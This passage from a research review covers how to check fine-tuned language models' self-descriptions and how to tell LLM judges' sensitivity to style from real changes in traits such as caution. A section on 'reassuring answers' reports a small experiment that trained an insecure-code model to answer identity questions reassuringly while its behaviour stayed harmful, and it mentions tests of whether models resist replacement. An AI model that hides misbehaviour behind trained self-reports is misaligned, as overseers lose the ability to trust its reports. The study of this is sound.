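| **Standard introspection adapter** | 62% | 62% | 45% |
| **DAIA** | 67% | 64% | 54% |

The models without an adapter did worse than guessing, probably in part because of the scoring. An answer counted only if it contained exactly one of five set phrases, such as "slightly riskier", and these models had not been trained to use those phrases. The low scores therefore don't show that ordinary fine-tuned models have no information about the side effects of their fine-tuning.

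The last column is the hardest test, and DAIA was only about 4 percentage points more accurate there than always giving the most common label. That comparison understates DAIA's performance, because a method can get high accuracy by repeating a common answer. The average F1 score, which weights the three labels equally, was 22 for always giving the most common label, 35 for DAIA and 36 for the probe. So DAIA had learned something about the changes, but not clearly more than an outside classifier could read from the activations. Yoshida and colleagues agree that these results alone don't show that introspection has a practical advantage.

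An adapter can also write a report in ordinary language, which a probe can't do. To score these reports, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna compare each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and write ten reference reports per category. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated the adapter's report from 1 to 5 for precision, meaning how well the ten references supported its claims. Unsupported claims lowered the rating even if they were plausible, but omissions didn't.

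A report with a single correct claim could therefore score 5 for precision. To prevent such a report from doing well overall, the researchers also rated coverage, meaning how many of the main findings the report included, and combined the two:

combined score = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

A report that scored 5 for precision and 1 for coverage would get a combined score of about 1.7. Both adapters improved the combined score in all six comparisons with the unaided models, and DAIA always did better than the standard adapter. But precision here means agreement with the references, not accuracy about the model. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the original safety tests, so it could have made the same mistake in the tests, the references and the ratings.

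It is also doubtful that the reports are self-descriptions in the ordinary sense, because the adapter learned to write them from measurements the researchers had made. In that respect it resembles an instrument attached to the model. Still, the reports seem to depend on what fine-tuning changed. When the researchers replaced some of a safer model's activations with those of a riskier one, the answer moved towards "riskier", and the reverse replacement had the opposite effect. They chose pairs of models that had already described themselves correctly, so the experiment shows how correct reports arise but not how common they are.

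### Reassuring answers from training

Developers can also train a model's self-description directly, without making its other behaviour match. In a small experiment described on an online forum, a participant in an AI safety course fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on insecure code. He then trained it on a mixture of insecure code and reassuring answers to questions about its identity. An LLM judge rated the model's first answers to new identity questions as slightly less evasive than those of a model trained only on secure code (17.5 compared with 20.1).

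Each question had six follow-ups, which asked the model to justify its answer, examine its assumptions and respond to a critic. The rating for evasiveness rose to 38.1 by the fifth answer, then fell. Follow-ups might therefore reveal something that a single question misses. But the reassuring training covered the opening questions and not the follow-ups, so the model may have become more evasive only because it hadn't been trained to answer them.

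The experiment is weak evidence that the model was hiding harmful behaviour. The model's code scored 70.9 out of 100 for harm, lower than the 72.8 for the model trained only on secure examples, and Llama already wrote insecure code before any fine-tuning. The experiment also covered only one model and four test questions. In an earlier attempt, the model was trained on the reassuring answers after the insecure code instead of on a mix of the two, and this removed the misalignment. Training a self-description can therefore also change behaviour, depending on what else is in the data.

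### When self-description adds information

A model's description of itself adds information when it predicts behaviour that the model wasn't trained to describe. Suppose a developer trains a model to be warmer, then asks it whether it now agrees more often with mistaken users. If the training data included the answer, the reply shows only that the model learned the data. Otherwise, researchers can check the reply against how often the model agreed with mistaken users before and after the training.

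Most models trained to be warm might become more agreeable, so one of them could correctly say that it had by repeating what is usually true. To rule this out, researchers would need to ask many fine-tuned models, including some that hadn't become more agreeable. They could also show the training data to a different model and ask it to predict the change. If its predictions were as accurate as the self-descriptions, the self-descriptions would contain only what an outsider could infer.

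Self-descriptions could be less accurate than a probe and still be useful if they were right about some of the models the probe gets wrong. Suppose a probe is right about 80 of 100 models, and self-descriptions are right about 70, including 15 of the 20 that the probe gets wrong. A disagreement between the two would then be a good reason to test that model more thoroughly.

The trained self-conceptions come closest to meeting this standard, because they predicted how models would respond to being replaced by a copy. Researchers could extend the test from statements to actions by giving the same models control of a simulated server and seeing which files they protect.

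## Do graders and classifiers measure character or style?

To check a model's description of itself, researchers need a separate measure of its behaviour. For a trait such as caution, they usually use an LLM judge. If the judge gives higher scores to longer or more formal responses, fine-tuning a model to write that way can raise its caution score without making its advice more careful.

Classifiers can mislead researchers in the same way. A classifier can identify most models from their output even when the words are shuffled, so it may need little more than vocabulary. The classifier that Maiya and colleagues used to test whether personas persist under pressure may have recognised only the personas' phrasing.

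### How a judge scores a trait

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) includes the full instructions for its judge, GPT-4.1-mini. To score frustration, the judge receives one response, a list of signs to look for, and a scale from 0 to 1 with descriptions of five levels. A response scores 0 if it is neutral or positive, 0.5 if its tone is consistently frustrated or heavy, and 1 if it expresses frustration directly and throughout. The judge returns only a number, which doesn't show which words affected the score.

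Tone is reasonable evidence of frustration but weaker evidence of refusal, which is a matter of the model's stance toward the request. Yet a response can score 0.5 on the refusal scale for adding significant unrequested caveats. A model that became more long-winded about risks could therefore appear to refuse more, even if it still answered every question.

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) shows how much manner alone can change a score. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts with no information about any user, and a judge rated how personalised each answer was from 1 to 10. The model's ordinary answers averaged 1.90. The average rose to 3.92 when a system prompt asked for warmth, and to 8.89 when the prompt told the model to write as if it knew the user well.

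Some judges are less affected by surface features. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated system that scores written answers to scenario questions. Padding an answer with meaningless text didn't raise its score, and repeating text usually lowered it. Longer words and more complex sentences made little or no difference. Researchers therefore have to test the judge they use rather than assume it has a particular bias.

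Personality scores also depend on how researchers set up the judge. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) reports that ratings of how well a response fits a persona changed noticeably when the scale had seven points instead of five. The ratings also depended on the judge's temperature and the choice of judge model. Because fine distinctions are unreliable, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a judge only to sort responses into three broad groups. Even then, about a fifth of the judge's selections disagreed with human labels.

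### When presentation outweighs substance

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas taken from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the claims more confident or the language grander. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few combined the two, such as an empty idea in visionary language. The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once without background literature, once with papers from the same field and once with papers chosen for that idea.

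The researchers calculated three measures. Style shift is the average absolute difference in score between a restyled version of an idea and a plain paraphrase of it. Substance recognition is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher. Adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language beats a poor one in persuasive language. The table shows each measure averaged over the three settings.

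| Judge | Style shift (points) | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |
| **Average** | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |

The averages are close to what coin tosses would give, but a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%, because ties count as failures. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, came close to this. With background papers from the same field, its style shift was only 0.08, but its other two results were both 0%. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse. A judge can therefore seem unaffected by style because it gives nearly every text the same score.

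Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring hardly helped. Their average style shift was 0.58 with this instruction and 0.57 without it, and substance recognition rose only from 50% to 55%.

The style shift probably overstates the bias. It uses absolute differences, so random variation in a judge's scores also increases it. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points, and clarity ought to depend partly on presentation. Restyling also sometimes changed the substance. Two people checked a sample and found that 5 of the 40 versions in the most heavily promotional style had not preserved the original idea.

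These figures show that judges can respond to style when the content stays much the same, and that some do so far more than others. But they can't be used to estimate bias in trait scores. Confident wording shouldn't affect an idea's score for rigour, but it is legitimate evidence of how cautious a speaker is. Even the direction of the error could differ, since a judge that overrates confident ideas might also underrate the caution of confident advice. To test a judge of caution, researchers could write the same advice in several styles and compare the scores.

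### Testing the judge

Spohn and colleagues chose their judge by having each candidate score the same responses twice from 1 to 10, once for following a principle, such as being persuasive, and once for avoiding it. The two scores should add up to about 11, so a response that gets 8 for being persuasive should get about 3 for avoiding it. Across many responses, the two scores should also correlate at close to −1. Both tests are necessary because a judge that always answered 5 and 6 would pass the first without distinguishing between responses.

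This check can detect a judge that gives high scores to anything well written, but not one that scores length instead of caution. Such a judge might give a long answer 9 for caution and 2 for its opposite, and a short answer 3 and 8. The two scores add up to 11 for each answer and their correlation is −1, although the judge has measured only length.

Spohn and colleagues also cancel bias by reversing a random half of the scores (replacing s with 11 − s) and averaging over ten principles. The ordinary, warm and falsely personal answers then all averaged between 5.4 and 5.5. This works for personalisation, because a model that knows nothing about its user should get a neutral score, but it would not work for measuring warmth, because the reversals cancel real differences in tone along with the bias.

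Another check is to compare several judges. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite users' messages in the style of invented people. Four judges decided whether each of 100 rewrites had adopted the right style. Two of the judges agreed on 87% of the rewrites, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. Both approved at least 92% of the rewrites, so they would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. A set with more failures would have better tested whether the judges could recognise them.

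Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. When Doan and colleagues mixed rewritten messages with real ones, three judges labelled 83% to 89% of the rewrites as human writing, and none could tell rewrites from real messages better than chance. In a separate test, a trained classifier distinguished real messages from their rewrites 84.6% of the time.

Judges that compare two responses may also favour the one they see first. Doan and colleagues randomised the order, while VibeCheck used both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Suppose one model is warmer in every pair, but the judge picks the first response regardless of warmth in 40% of them. With a random order, the warmer model wins about 80% of the time: 60% on merit plus half of the other 40%. With both orders, it wins 60% and ties 40%. Randomising stops the bias from favouring either model, but judging each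 pair in both orders also shows how often position decided the result.

### What researchers can count without a judge

Malik and ElSherief measured two of their six personas by rule. They counted emojis for one and calculated the share of characters that were capital letters for the other. They used a judge for the other four, which were refusal, frustration and two cultural personas, because these depend on what the words mean. A rule that searched for "I can't help" would find "I can't help with that", but it would also find "I can't help admiring your plan" and miss a model that avoided the question by changing the subject.

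A rule can still measure the wrong thing. Malik and ElSherief counted emojis without dividing by length, so a model that wrote twice as much in the same style would score twice as high.

For the other personas, the paper compares the judge with two human raters on 120 responses. The judge's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.96 and 0.99 for the Chinese persona, but only at 0.65 and 0.70 for frustration. The two raters' frustration scores correlated with each other at 0.86, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the judge's lower correlations. The paper also reports that the judge's scores were always within 1 point of the raters', but any two scores on its 0-to-1 scale would be.

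Doan and colleagues used rules for emojis, capitals and punctuation, and measured how much each rewrite had changed the text:

edit distance = fewest single-character changes ÷ length of the longer text

Edit distance can show, without a judge, that a model's wording has changed, but it doesn't measure stance. Changing "You should lend it" to "You should not lend it" reverses the advice, yet the distance is only 0.18. Changing it to "Definitely lend it" gives 0.50, even though the advice is the same.

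### Rewriting responses in a neutral style

If a judge can't ignore style, researchers can try to remove the style before the judge sees the response:

1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, and have a judge score their responses for caution.
2. Have a third model rewrite all the responses in one plain style, keeping every claim, recommendation and warning. It shouldn't know which model wrote which response.
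3. Have the same judge score the rewrites.
4. Compare the gap between the models before and after rewriting.

*Content vs. Form* (2026) uses this idea to study why essays by people from different socioeconomic backgrounds receive different scores. It treats the score gap that remains after neutral rewriting as a difference in content.

In this invented example, the judge scores caution from 0 to 100.

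| | Original responses | Neutral rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 50 | 53 |
| **Fine-tuned model** | 62 | 57 |
| **Gap** | 12 | 4 |

Rewriting the advice to remove its style reduced the gap from 12 points to 4. The remaining 4 points suggest that the fine-tuned model's advice was also more cautious, provided that the rewriter removed the style and nothing else.

The 4 points might also be noise. To check, researchers can rewrite two sets of responses from the original model and compare their scores. Any difference between the sets reflects random variation in the model, the rewriter and the judge. This control can't detect a mistake that the rewriter makes only with the fine-tuned model's style, because both sets come from the original model.

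The share of the gap that disappeared with the style is also uncertain. Even if the original gap were exactly 12 points, a remaining gap of between 2 and 6 points would put that share between 50% and 83%.

### What the rewriter can get wrong

A rewriter may not remove all of the style, and what remains makes the difference in stance look too large. *ECHO* (2026) measured this with a method for linking anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. The method got 0.43 bits of information from the style of the original reviews and 0.17 bits after they were rewritten in neutral academic English. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates. *ECHO* didn't adapt the method to the rewritten reviews, so an adapted method might have found more of the original style.

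The information from content fell only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. This is encouraging, but the content that links a review to a paper may mostly be subject matter, and a rewrite could keep the subject while weakening the review's recommendation.

If the rewriter removes warnings along with the style, the difference in stance will look too small. For example, it might shorten "Lend it, but only if you could manage without the money" to "Lend it if you can afford to", which removes most of the warning about losing the money.

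Rewriters can also add content. In Doan and colleagues' collection, a strict check found added content in 18.5% of the rewritten messages. Asking for a persona caused some of these additions, but Ministral-3-14B added content to 8.9% of messages even without a persona, while Gemma-4-31B added none. The measured rate therefore depends on the rewriter. It also depends on the check, since a more lenient one passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict one had flagged.

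Additions that affect both models' responses equally would largely cancel out. But a safety-trained rewriter might add a warning only where one was missing, making the less cautious model look more cautious than it is. *Content vs. Form* describes a related problem. If the rewriter's style depends on the content, for instance because it writes more formally about risky plans, the difference in style will count as a difference in content.

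People can check a sample of the rewrites. For *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), raters separately scored how well a rewrite preserved the content and how well it changed the style. Both scores are necessary because a rewriter that copied the text unchanged would preserve the content perfectly.

*RATE* (2024) describes a check that uses a second rewrite to reverse the first. In the invented example, the rewriter would put the fine-tuned model's neutral responses back into their original style. If their average rose from 57 back to 62, the first rewrite had probably removed little except style. If it reached only 59, something else had probably changed. Even a return to 62 wouldn't prove that the first rewrite had removed little else, because the rewriter might add new warnings to suit the more cautious style.

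Researchers could also improve persona vectors by calculating them from neutral rewrites, because vectors calculated from ordinary responses include the way a model expresses a trait. They would have to rewrite both sets of responses being compared, because a classifier or vector could otherwise pick up the rewriter's style. Doan and colleagues' classifier distinguished real messages from paraphrases 75.9% of the time, even when the paraphrases imitated no persona.

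### Controls for the training

Suppose the 4-point gap is well above the noise and people have approved the rewrites. As in Kaplan's study, researchers would still need to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. They could do this by training another copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text. If that copy's rewritten responses scored 3 points above the original model's, only 1 of the 4 points would be due to the content of the cautious examples.

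Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If three versions gave gaps of 1, 4 and 7 points, the average would still be 4, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 11. Collecting thousands more responses from one version wouldn't narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

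The test prompts should differ from the training examples and from any prompts used to design the measure, because the choice of prompts can change the results substantially. Malik and ElSherief identified directions for each persona from a model's activations on mathematics problems, then measured how far they could strengthen or weaken the persona. The range for emojis was 77% smaller on general instructions than on mathematics, while the range for refusal was more than two and a half times as large on harmful requests.

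Finally, researchers should give the model a choice with consequences instead of relying only on what it writes. They could ask it to free up space on a simulated server and record whether it backs up files before deleting them. A log can record this without a judge, so the model's tone can't affect the score. If the fine-tuned model made backups more often than the original, its caution would extend beyond its wording. This might be a habit specific to files, so the test should also include other decisions, such as whether to confirm a payment before sending it.

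### When style is part of the character

A critic could object that neutral rewriting removes part of the character being measured. People often judge someone's character from their manner, and a person who is always gentle with others has a gentle character even if their advice is ordinary. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a judge's scores as estimates of the personality that a model's words convey, not of its "true" personality. Style is evidence for such estimates, so rewriting shouldn't remove it.

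The objection is right about warmth. If fine-tuning made a model kinder without changing its advice, rewriting the answers in a neutral tone would remove almost all of the gap in warmth. The model would still have become warmer, because warmth is an attitude that tone conveys. The gap before rewriting measures the change in warmth, and the rewrites are useful only for testing whether something else changed with it.

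Caution is harder to classify, because phrases like "perhaps" and "I'm not certain" are habits of speech that also indicate how much to rely on the advice. Researchers could make two sets of rewrites, one that keeps these phrases and one that removes them. If the 12-point gap fell to 9 points in the first set and 4 in the second, other features of style would account for 3 points, the expressions of uncertainty for 5, and the advice itself for 4. Stance would then account for 9 points if it includes expressions of uncertainty, or 4 if they count as style. Both definitions are reasonable, but researchers should choose one before they see the scores, so that they can't pick whichever supports the conclusion they expected.
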